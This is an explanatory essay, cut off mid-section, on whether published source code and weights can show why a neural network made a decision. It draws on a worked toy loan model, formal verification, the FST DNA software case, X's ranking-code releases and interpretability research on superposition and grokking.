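# Whether source code and weights can show how a neural network decides

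## What code and weights contain, and what the critique says

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, rather than from written rules as in an ordinary program. Engineers write a program that multiplies, adds and compares. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large network, until the outputs are right often enough to be useful. Companies and public bodies use these networks to sort applications, read medical scans and draft text, and people sometimes want to know why a decision went against them. One common proposal is to publish the program, the numbers or both, so that anyone can inspect them.

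A network's source code and weights largely determine what it would do with a given input, but nobody can simply read the reasons for a decision in them. The files also don't show that anyone ran the network on a particular day for a particular applicant. The UK government's science office made that last point in 2016, in a sentence about "static code", meaning code as stored in a file, apart from any run of it. A network small enough to work out by hand helps show what that sentence gets right.

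### A loan model with three weights

Suppose a lender's model takes two inputs, an applicant's income and debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds. It computes

h = a·income + b·debt

score = 1 + c·max(0, h)

and approves the loan if the score is positive. The expression max(0, h) keeps h when h is above zero and replaces it with zero otherwise.

Written in a programming language, those lines are the model's source code, the human-readable program that defines, trains or runs it. The fixed sequence of operations (multiply, add, set negative results to zero, multiply again, add one) is the architecture. The letters a, b and c stand for the weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Running the trained model on an applicant is called inference. During inference, the program computes h, then max(0, h), then the score. These intermediate numbers are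 called activations, and they differ from one applicant to the next while the weights stay the same.

Suppose an applicant has income 1 and debt 2. With the weights (a, b, c) = (1, −1, 2), h is 1 − 2 = −1, the max step turns that into 0, and the score is 1, an approval. With the same code but the weights (1, 1, −2), h is 3 and the score is 1 − 6 = −5, a refusal. Deleting the max step from the code while keeping the first set of weights makes the score 1 + c·h = 1 − 2 = −1, which changes the original approval to a refusal.

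| Weights (a, b, c) | Code | Income 1, debt 2 | Whom the model approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2) | with the max step | score 1, approve | everyone |
| (1, −1, 2) | without it | score −1, refuse | anyone whose debt is less than their income plus £5,000 |
| (1, 1, −2) | with the max step | score −5, refuse | anyone whose income and debt together come to less than £5,000 |
| (1, 1, −2) | without it | score −5, refuse | the same people |

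The last column gives the rule that the lender is in effect applying, which neither file contains on its own. The model in the top row approves everybody, because the max step sets every negative h to 0 and the weight c is positive, so the score can never fall below 1. Someone who had only the weights, 1 on income and −1 on debt, would wrongly guess that debt counts against an applicant. The bottom two rows show that the effect of a line of code depends on the weights it is used with. The same edit that overturned one model's decisions makes no difference to the other, because income and debt are never negative and so h never is either.

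A training program sets a, b and c. It runs the model on past applicants for whom the lender knows the right answer, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that moves the score toward that answer. Say the weights start at (1, 1, −2), and our applicant repaid an earlier loan, so the model ought to approve. The score of −5 is too low. Calculus shows that a small increase in a changes the score by −2 times that amount, in b by −4 times, and in c by 3 times. The program therefore lowers a and b and raises c in those proportions. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.8, 0.6, −1.7) and the score rises to −2.4. Two more steps bring the weights to about (0.48, −0.04, −1.39) and the score to about 0.45, which is an approval. Training produced the weight of −0.04 for debt without anyone choosing it or changing the code.

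### From three weights to billions

Real networks repeat this small pattern a vast number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes a network as layers of connected nodes, with a weight for the strength of each connection. The nodes are called neurons because they are loosely modelled on brain cells. The loan model's h, with its cut-off at zero, is one such neuron. In a network that processes images, the early layers might pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network develops these features during training, without programmers specifying them. For the leading general-purpose models, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a further stage refines the model for particular uses.

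The code, by contrast, can be very short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a single file of 200 lines of Python code that trains and runs a GPT, the family of language model behind ChatGPT. The file contains a model architecture, the procedure for adjusting the weights and the loop that produces text. Karpathy regards everything that larger programs add as a matter of efficiency. According to Rezha Julio's *Demystifying AI*, the file imports only three standard Python modules. Someone who reads it learns how this family of models works in general, but next to nothing about how a particular model will answer a particular question, because that depends on the text the model was trained on and the weights that training produced.

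People also seldom use a model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Developers often add filters that block certain inputs or outputs. For judging a decision, the deployed system includes the model, its prompts and settings, its data sources and filters, and the people who act on its output. If the lender adds a separate check that refuses anyone under 21, that check decides some cases but appears in neither the two formulas nor the three weights.

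How much of this an outsider can get hold of depends on the developer. The OECD's *AI openness* breaks an AI model into code, documentation and data (counting the weights as data) and notes that a developer can open or restrict each of them separately. Three kinds of release cover most cases:

- In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface.
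- In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and the code that runs them, whether or not the training data are public.
- In a fully open release, the developer also publishes the training code and the training data, so that others could in principle repeat the training.

People disagree about which of these should be called "open source". Open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large models that others build on) in 2025, by the OECD's count. The best of them trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. So it is common for someone to have both the code and the weights and to have to decide what they prove.

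### The 2016 sentence on static code

The UK Government Office for Science published a short report, *Artificial intelligence*, on 9 November 2016. It is based mainly on a seminar about the legal and ethical issues that artificial intelligence raises, which the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, hosted in February 2016. Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired the seminar with Mark Sedwill, the senior official at the Home Office. The report also draws on a workshop run by the innovation charity Nesta, an evidence session for the Royal Society's review of machine learning, and conversations with researchers in universities and at Microsoft. According to an annex, the views in the report are those of the Chief Scientific Adviser. The report is an introduction for policy-makers and presents no experiments, so its remarks on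 code have to be judged as arguments.

Those remarks come in a discussion of who should answer for a machine's decisions. The report notes that many experts had called for transparency about which algorithms an organisation uses, with which parameters and data, and to what end. It then lists the obstacles. Understanding such material takes technical skill. Security or commercial interests may weigh against full disclosure, and people who know an algorithm's parameters may change their behaviour to game it. The objection the report treats as most fundamental would hold even for a skilled reader with complete access: "simply sharing static code provides no assurance" that an organisation really relied on that code when it decided a given case, or that the code handles real data as its programmers intended.

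That sentence does not mention weights, and the loan model shows why the omission matters. The code of a hand-written program at least contains the program's rule, but a neural network's code does not contain its rule without the weights, so someone who receives only the code is worse off than the sentence implies. Adding the weights fixes only this problem. Weights are as static as code, so publishing them gives no more assurance about what the system did on a given day or how it will handle unfamiliar data.

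Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist then working as an engineer at the internet company CloudFlare, had already made this argument that February in a post for a London School of Economics blog. Kroll wrote that a decision-maker may release all the code supposedly behind a randomised decision and still give no assurance that the decision came from that code "rather than on a whim". He also warned that systems built with machine learning may behave differently from what their programmers believe. Both points appear in the government report's sentence, in the same order and in similar words. The report cites Kroll, but in a footnote to the phrase "procedural regularity" in the next paragraph, not to the sentence about code. Procedural regularity means that one announced rule was applied consistently in every case. Kroll proposed building systems that can prove this without revealing the rule,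 an idea he and several co-authors later developed in a law-review article.

Kroll gives the example of a computerised lottery. An expert who reads the software can confirm that it calls for a random selection. But the program draws its randomness from the time of day, hard drive and network activity, and mouse movements at the moment of the draw, and nobody can recreate that state afterwards. Publishing all the code would therefore not let anyone confirm that the right person won. A televised draw with numbered balls is easier to verify, even though nobody has published the mechanics of the balls, because the audience watches the selection take place.

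A lottery is a hard case because it is meant to depend on chance. The loan model involves no chance, so an outsider with the code, the weights and the applicant's figures can quickly recompute the score. But a matching score doesn't prove that the model made the decision. If the published weights are (1, 1, −2) and the lender refused our applicant, the recomputed score of −5 agrees with the refusal. It would also agree if a loan officer had disliked the applicant's surname and never opened the program. A mismatch is more informative. If the published weights had been (1, −1, 2), with which the model approves everybody, the refusal would show that something other than the published model, run on those figures, had decided the case.

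### Code, data and people

The Government Office for Science mentioned three technical remedies that researchers were exploring: proofs of procedural regularity, machine-learning tools that look for anomalous outcomes, and distributed ledgers (shared records that no single party controls) to track an algorithm's use. According to the office, an evaluator learns least from looking at the algorithm alone, more from examining it as it acts on data, and most from studying the algorithm and the data together with the people whom the system affects and those who work with it.

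It places people at the top because their behaviour produces the next round of data. The report's example is predictive policing, where software uses past arrests to forecast where crime will occur. Arrest figures depend partly on where officers choose to patrol, and the forecasts may influence that choice. Nobody could discover this feedback loop by reading the program or by testing it on last year's arrests, because those figures already reflect where officers patrolled.

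As advice about a system's effects on the world, the ranking seems right, although the report supports it with only this one example and no measurements. It does not hold for every purpose. An investigator could spend a year among the lender's staff and customers and still not know whether the weights on the lender's website are the ones on its server. Comparing the two files would be more useful for that than any amount of fieldwork. The report also suggests that understanding specific decisions may be less productive than asking whether the system achieves a desirable end. A regulator can perhaps take that view, but it offers little to an applicant the lender refused, who is interested in only one decision.

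The report left the question of how to proceed to a study of data governance that the Royal Society and the British Academy were then preparing. That study set out principles of data protection, but a committee of the UK Parliament later found that it had not addressed algorithms more generally. In January 2023, a government summary, *Rapid Technology Assessment*, still described AI decisions as often hard to explain when billions of complex parameters are involved.

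### Three questions in one objection

Someone who says that "the code proves nothing" may mean any of three things, and the evidence that would answer them differs:

- What rule does the model follow?
- Did that model make this decision?
- Does the model behave in use as its makers expect?

In the loan example, one can settle any of these without settling the others. The table above gives the complete rule for each pair of code and weights, but it doesn't show whether the lender used that pair on the day of the decision. A trustworthy log might show that the lender ran exactly the published files on the applicant's figures, but if the network had a billion weights, the applicant would be no closer to knowing why the answer was no.

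A model's behaviour in use can go wrong even when everything else is in order. The weights (1, 1, −2) approve an applicant with an income of £3,000 and no debt, because the income enters as 0.3 and the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If staff at one branch typed incomes in plain pounds, the same applicant's income would enter as 3,000, the score would fall to −5,999, and the branch would refuse everyone who earns anything. The published model would have made those decisions by following its rule exactly, and a reader would find no fault in either file.

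It is also harder to tell who decided when a person stands between the model and the outcome. The Government Office for Science expected that many government decisions would always involve such a person, but it saw two problems with the role. An official who never questions the model's advice provides no oversight, so the decision is in effect automatic. One who overrides the advice risks looking reckless if things turn out badly. If the lender's files produce a recommendation to approve but the applicant received a refusal letter, the lender may have used different weights, or a person may have overridden the model.

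### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Philosophers of science had been arguing about similar problems in climate modelling and particle physics, where the people who build a program often cannot see how it works. The philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguished three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

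Creel's central claim is that each of these can exist without the others. This contradicts an older view, which she attributes to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that a person who can break a computation into steps and follow them thereby comes to understand the whole. Neural networks are her best counterexample. Someone with the input and the weights can trace how each of thousands of neurons responds to a new image and arrive at the classification. That person has seen every step but not the algorithm, and still does not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. The 2016 report held that the process inside a deep network "cannot be displayed in human-understandable terms". Creel's claim is more careful because it leaves room for further analysis to recover some of the algorithm.

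She also points out that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that it produces. In the loan example, the learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts a, b and c, and one can understand it perfectly. The learned algorithm is whatever rule the code follows with the resulting weights, such as "approve everyone". A company that describes its training method in detail has disclosed the learning algorithm, but the person it turned down was probably asking about the learned one.

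Her examples of run transparency come from other fields. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons and corrupt the data, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal the error. She also discusses the scores that some American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Many of these scores rely on the number of prior arrests, so they reflect any racial difference in the chance of arrest for the same conduct. Finding that problem requires knowing how the data were collected and how the software uses them.

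Creel's categories partly fit the three questions. Knowing what rule the model follows is functional transparency about the learned algorithm, which structural transparency may help provide but doesn't guarantee. Checking whether the model behaves as expected in use requires run transparency over a great many runs. It also requires a statement of what the makers expected, which none of her three kinds of transparency provides.

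Creel's account fits least well the question of whether the published model made this decision. Run transparency covers what actually happened on one occasion, but Creel expressly sets aside the opacity that arises when a company or government conceals information, and writes about skilled people trying to understand systems they work with themselves. A physicist has little reason to suspect that the logs of her own experiment are false. The refused applicant has to rely on the lender's logs, if the lender provides any, and the lender may have an interest in what they show. The applicant therefore needs evidence that would hold up even if the lender were dishonest.

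## Reading the source code

Suppose the refused applicant obtains the lender's program but not its weights. An expert can still establish some facts for certain by reading the program without running it, a method programmers call static analysis. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) sets out what the method can achieve and where it fails.

A reader can learn what data a program takes in, what kinds of output it can produce, and where it treats some inputs differently from others. The loan program takes in income and debt but no surname or postcode, so those can affect the score only through income or debt. If the lender's separate age check is the line "if age is below 21, refuse", the reader knows the exact cut-off and that the check treats all applicants under 21 alike. A single test case is then enough to show how the check treats that whole group. Kroll and colleagues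 recommend combining code reading with testing in this way, because tests alone can cover only a small share of the possible inputs.

The most valuable thing a reader can establish is an invariant, a fact about the program that holds whatever data it receives. Some of the loan program's invariants also hold whatever its weights are. An applicant with no income and no debt gives h = 0 and a score of 1, so the model approves them. And if the model refuses somebody, it also refuses anyone with twice that person's income and twice their debt. This is because a refusal means that c·max(0, h) is −1 or lower, and doubling both inputs doubles h, which lowers the score further. A reader can prove both facts without seeing the weights, but still can't tell whether the model approves everybody or almost nobody.

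Programmers can make such proofs easier by planning for them. Some programming languages rule out whole classes of mistake, and the aviation industry uses related techniques to keep guidance software from crashing. A more demanding approach is to write a precise specification and a computer-checkable proof that the code meets it. Kroll and colleagues consider this the most helpful thing a programmer can do for a later reviewer, where it is feasible. But a precise specification can be hard to write when it has to reflect laws and policies, which are often vague on purpose.

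### What careful readers miss

In 2014 security researchers found a flaw, later named Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, open-source software that web servers use to encrypt traffic. Anyone could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and get back whatever was stored next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords. The programmer had left out a length check. According to Kroll and colleagues, this common error passed the project's own review and then remained in the public source code for two years. Commercial tools built to find this kind of mistake missed it because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they looked for.

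In a speech at the European Parliament, *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, the technology scholar danah boyd (2016) pointed out that thousands of skilled people worked with OpenSSL, businesses had every incentive to keep it safe, and everyone agreed on what it ought to do. People who read a lending or news-feed program may not even agree on what it should do. Heartbleed is good evidence that expert readers can overlook a serious fault for a long time. It is weaker evidence against publishing code, since neither work compares OpenSSL with similar programs that outsiders could not read.

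The mistake in OpenSSL was accidental, but a lender with something to hide could deliberately write code that misleads reviewers. Kroll and colleagues mention the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write programs that do something malicious, such as miscounting votes, but pass inspection by other programmers. They also cite a back door in Juniper's network security devices that went unnoticed for years despite considerable expert review.

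A reader may also understand every line and still be wrong about what the program does, because part of its behaviour comes from outside the file. Most programs depend on other people's software, and the same line can do very different things with a different version of that software. Suppose the loan program uses a standard library to load its spreadsheet of applicants. If one version of the library turns a blank income into zero and the next rejects the row, the lender's decisions change even though nobody has edited the lender's code. Some programs' behaviour also depends on their settings or on what else is running on the machine. Reviewers therefore need a list of exact versions and settings along with the code.

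### What the halting problem rules out

Kroll and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for doubt. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written such a checker. It can then be used to build a contrary program, which takes the code of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would finish when run on its own code. The contrary program loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. If the contrary program finishes when run on its own code, the checker must have answered that it would not, and if it runs forever, the checker must have answered that it would finish. The checker is wrong either way, so nobody can have written it.

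Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. For example, a tool that could determine whether any given program approves every applicant could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program P finishes on an input x, we could write a lending program that first runs P on x and then approves whoever applied. This lending program approves everybody if P finishes and never answers anybody if it doesn't, so checking it with the tool would show whether P finishes. The same argument works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

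These theorems rule out a tool that works on every possible program, but a reviewer can still prove something about one particular program. Kroll and colleagues accept that testing can establish invariants for restricted classes of program. But they go too far in concluding that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. A page of arithmetic is enough to work out the loan model's complete rule, even though nobody designed the model for verification.

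Neural networks are in one respect easier to analyse than programs in general. A trained network with a fixed number of neurons, fixed numerical precision and a maximum input length stops after a fixed number of steps. It has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a reviewer could try them all. If the loan model takes incomes and debts in whole pounds up to a million, there are about a trillion cases, which a computer could score in about 17 minutes at a billion a second. A language model runs its network repeatedly to produce text, but that process is also finite if the text's length is capped. Turing's result could apply to a system that loops without limit and writes to unlimited storage, though no real machine has unlimited storage.

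For larger networks, the obstacle is the amount of computation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, can take more than 10^362,000 different forms, which is far too many to try. A reviewer can use the network's structure instead. Many networks consist of neurons like the loan model's, called ReLU neurons, which are on when h is above zero and off otherwise. Once the reviewer fixes which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic that standard methods can check quickly. The number of cases to check can double with each neuron, from two for the loan model's single neuron to as many as 2^n for a network with n of them.

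Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that determining whether some input in a given range can produce an output in a given range is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case, so we should not expect a shortcut that always works. Their own tool did much better than the worst case by splitting a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary. They tested it on 45 networks for a system that prevents collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and therefore up to 2^300 cases, a 91-digit number. The tool proved some safety properties and found inputs that violated others, but some checks took more than a day and a few ran out of time.

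Those networks had about 13,000 weights each. Engineers have since built faster tools, but a model with billions of weights is much harder to verify, and for most questions people ask about such models, nobody has specified the property to be proved. A lender can fairly say that verifying its network may take more computation than is practical, and a reviewer can then ask about the network's size and the exact property at issue. The lender would be wrong to say that verification is mathematically impossible.

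### A DNA program in court

The best argument for publishing code comes from a program that used a rule written by people. In 2010 New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. It calculated how much more probable a sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. Prosecutors presented that number to juries.

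For more than five years, defence lawyers tried and failed to have experts examine the program, while the office used it in over 1,300 criminal cases. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to give the source code to the defence in one case. Nathaniel Adams, a software engineer working for the defence, found an undisclosed function in the code. Under certain conditions, this function discarded the data from a location in the genome before calculating the result, which could remove evidence that helped the defendant. The judge later allowed the code to become public.

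Adams, Jeanna Matthews and other researchers measured the function's effect. Their paper, *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), reports that the function discarded data in 104 of 439 samples (23.7 percent) from the office's own validation study. The change tended to push results toward wrongly including people whose DNA was not in a sample.

The defence probably could not have found this without the source code. Someone with only the program's outputs would have seen a number for each suspect and had no reason to think that the office had left out data. The researchers had to run the program to find out how often the function mattered, but they knew what to measure only because Adams had read the code. The case is also evidence against the suggestion that code is too technical to be worth disclosing, since one expert with access was enough to find the function.

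FST was not a neural network. Its developers wrote an explicit instruction to discard data, so a reader could find that step and say what it did. The programs that surround a neural network also contain many instructions, which clean the data, apply cut-offs and filter the results, and disclosure can expose these too. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has made several disclosures, with less and less of the rule written as instructions.

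### What X published

X's "For You" feed chooses which posts to show each user. For each candidate post, a learned model predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a number and adds up the results:

score = Σ (coefficient × predicted probability)

After some further adjustments and filters, posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. X calls the coefficients "weights", although they are set by its engineers rather than learned in training. When the company first published code on 31 March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that outsiders could determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

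The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan assessed that release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Twitter had published the code that trained its ranking models but neither the trained models nor the data, which would have exposed users' private behaviour. Outsiders therefore could not run the models to find out why a particular post had reached a particular person. For most categories of rule-breaking content, Twitter did not publish even the code that trained the detection models. Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was the coefficients, which Twitter changed often, kept outside the main code and had to publish separately.

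Reading the 2023 code did reveal one fact of the kind Adams found in FST. The program multiplied the score of a paying subscriber's post by 4 for users who followed the subscriber and by 2 for users who didn't. Twitter had advertised that it favoured subscribers' replies but had not mentioned this larger boost for their ordinary posts. Narayanan warned that the multipliers did not necessarily mean two or four times the audience, because a higher score affects reach through a long chain of reactions by users. Only the company could run the experiments needed to measure the effect.

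Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the same collection of code after a large update in September 2025. It had grown to about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so they started at the point where the program assembles a user's feed and worked backwards from each decision to the code and data behind it. They kept only code that the current feed could reach. They used an AI model to help trace references and checked its findings themselves.

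They found 13 places where running code relied on something X had not published. One was the ranking model. Another was the set of 30 coefficients, which were all set to 0.0 in the code and were to be replaced by real values when the system ran. A reader could see which reactions X predicted but not which of them it rewarded. X had also begun to use its language model, Grok, to label posts as spam, violent or low in quality. The filters that acted on some of these labels were easy to read, but the release did not define what counted as spam.

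The code still contained some numbers. The program dropped every post older than 48 hours before it ranked the rest. By default, it multiplied the score of a reply from someone the user didn't follow by 0.75 twice, which left 56.25 percent of the original score, but X could override both factors in operation. A reader could therefore learn how the reduction worked and what its default factors were, but not which factors X was using.

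Bekavac and Mayer found that the old boosts for paying subscribers no longer applied. X had removed some of the code for them, and the current feed never used the rest. A less careful reader could have reported that the boosts were still in effect. The disused files alone contained 36 references to settings that the release no longer defined. The ranking model still took a subscriber's paid status as an input. In 2023 anyone could read in the code that paying multiplied a score by 4. Two years later the model might raise a subscriber's score, lower it or ignore the subscription, and nobody could tell which from the code.

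In January 2026, X published a rewritten program in a new repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse this version. In its description of the code, X wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules of thumb. A hand-engineered feature is a measurement that programmers choose for a model, such as an author's reputation score. The new ranking model, Phoenix, instead uses the history of what a user has liked, replied to and shared. The description included the scoring formula but not its coefficients. In May 2026, X added a small trained version of Phoenix that outsiders could run, but still did not publish the coefficients.

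X published the coefficients on 13 August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting the news site TechCrunch, described the release as 10 to 15 times larger than the code already public. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists the coefficients: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing by copied link, −31.2 for blocking the author and −234 for reporting the post. Readers soon calculated that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to correct them. The coefficients multiply the model's predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has received, and a like is on average more than a thousand times more probable than a report.

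| Release | Coefficients | Ranking model | Detection of rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | published separately from the main code | training code, no trained model | most training code withheld |
| September 2025 | all 30 set to 0.0 | outside the release | filters readable, Grok's criteria withheld |
| January 2026 | formula without numbers | design of Phoenix | filter named in the description |
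| May 2026 | formula without numbers | small trained version | some classifiers added |
| August 2026 | published | full training and serving code | filters published, Grok-based prediction withheld |

By this measure X disclosed much more in 2026 than in 2023. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company deliberately withheld the Grok-based systems, saying that spammers could use them to get around its rules. Some hand-written rules remained. Antipov describes a penalty for several posts by the same author, a factor of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and a boost for new authors with few followers.

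A post's score depends on Phoenix's predictions as well as on the readable coefficients. Suppose Phoenix gives a post a 10 percent chance of a like from some user, a 1 percent chance of a reply and a 0.01 percent chance of a report. Leaving out the other reactions, the score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234, or about 0.077. If Phoenix put the chance of a report at 0.05 percent instead, that term would become −0.117 and the score would fall to −0.017. The coefficients are the same in both cases, so the post loses its place because one prediction differs by 0.04 percentage points, and no line of code explains why the model would predict one figure rather than the other.

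The predictions already came from learned models in 2023, so the change is one of degree. X has moved decisions such as how much to favour a paying subscriber from code that people can read into the model it trains. The code that remains readable is mostly the last step, where the company states how much it values each reaction. A regulator can now check there whether X rewards replies more than likes, but a user who wants to know why a post disappeared from other people's feeds needs the predictions.

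ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported that outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix themselves before the August release. Their runs are a useful check that the code works, but a model trained on other data may rank the same posts differently. According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, X did not publish the weights of the Phoenix model that ranks its users' feeds, and it blanked out several of the cut-offs for severe content.

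The repository also does not show that X runs the code it published. Musk said in March 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but Bekavac and Mayer counted only two substantial updates to the original repository after its release. In July 2026, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to compare the running system with the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

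## Reading the weights

A lender that hands over its weights along with its code has given the refused applicant everything needed to run the model. If the model is large, many people would say that the applicant is still no closer to an explanation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The architecture and the weights together fix what the model outputs for any input.
2. A single weight has no meaning that a person can read.
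3. So publishing the weights gives people complete information about the model without an understanding of it.

The first premise is nearly right. The output can also depend on settings, and a chatbot usually picks each word at random according to probabilities that the network computes, but the files contain all the arithmetic that produces those probabilities. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it led to the behaviour they saw. They could also record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. Recording a network's signals is easier than making sense of them. The computer scientist David Bau says in an interview with Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that neuroscientists may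 need five years to look at a handful of neurons in a mouse, whereas his field can look at billions of signals in minutes.

The argument needs a further reason why the weights stay unreadable when somebody studies them together. A single instruction in a compiled program, such as "add these two numbers", has no readable meaning either, yet engineers regularly work out what compiled programs do. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, similarly replies to sceptics that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

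Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the algorithms inside trained networks, look for such reasons and for ways around them. Part of the difficulty, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is that a network learns its capabilities and nobody designs them. A compiled program at least began as code that a person wrote.

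### Different numbers, same model

The loan model with weights (1, 1, −2) gave our applicant, with income 1 and debt 2, a score of −5. If the lender multiplies the weights on income and debt by ten and divides the last weight by ten, the weights become (10, 10, −0.2). Now h is 30 instead of 3, and the score is 1 − 0.2 × 30, which is still −5. The two models give every applicant the same score, and the same is true for any positive factor in place of ten. A weight of 10 on debt therefore doesn't mean debt matters ten times as much as it did with a weight of 1.

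In larger networks, reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged, as long as the weights into and out of each neuron move with it. This works because the next layer only adds up what it receives, and the order of addition doesn't matter. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, and the number of orderings for just one layer has more than 21,000 digits.

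Because of these symmetries, no dictionary can give weight number 70,112 the same meaning in every model. But they hinder understanding less than one might expect from the huge numbers. Someone who has worked out one ordering has worked out all of them, just as a programmer still understands a program after a colleague renames the variables.

### Several concepts in one neuron

A more serious difficulty is that the concepts a network uses often don't correspond to single neurons. Many neurons may together represent one concept, which is called distributed representation. According to *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, networks represent the days of the week as points around a loop, and do the same for the months of the year. The position on the loop identifies the day or month, so no neuron has to represent Tuesday on its own.

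One neuron may also help represent many concepts, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network representing more concepts than it has neurons, in directions almost at right angles to one another. Superposition depends on the concepts being sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time.

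Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The two activations could serve as coordinates on a sheet of paper, with negative values allowed. Each concept would be an arrow of length 1, and the five arrows would sit 72 degrees apart, with "dog" at 0 degrees, "apple" at 72 and "heart" at 144. When the input contains a dog, the activations are (1, 0). The next layer calculates how strongly each concept is present by measuring how far the activations point along its arrow. The result is 1 for dog, 0.31 for the arrows on either side and −0.81 for the other two. If the layer ignores anything below 0.4, only dog is left.

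If a dog and a heart appear together, their arrows add up to (0.19, 0.59). That gives 0.19 for dog, 0.19 for heart and 0.62 for apple, so the network would register an apple that isn't there. If dogs and hearts rarely occur together, this error does little harm, and the arrangement lets the network represent three extra concepts. The first neuron responds strongly to dogs, weakly to apples and a fifth concept, and negatively to hearts, so somebody who looks only at that neuron sees no obvious theme.

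A neuron can also respond to several concepts without crowding. Two concepts could each have their own neuron, but training may place them diagonally across the two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. The difference matters when reading the weights, because turning the axes fully separates two concepts arranged diagonally, but no choice of two axes can separate five concepts.

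### Two networks that people took apart

The argument's conclusion is a general claim, so one network understood from its weights is enough to refute it as stated. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed to have found meaningful algorithms in the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. One neuron detects cars, and its incoming weights show how. Window detectors raise its activation when they respond in the upper part of its field of view and lower it when they respond in the lower part. Wheel detectors do the opposite. A person can look at those weights, arranged as a small picture, and see that windows above wheels activate the neuron.

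That work explained only a fragment of a network. Three years later, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues published a more complete case in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). Training used the answers to 30 percent of the 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113). The network memorised those first, and much later began to answer the rest correctly.

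The researchers wanted to know what it had learned, and found that it used trigonometry. The network places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/113, so adding b means turning further by b's angle. The network had settled on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its attention layer and its 512 neurons combine the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get those of the sum, using identities that students learn at school, such as

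cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

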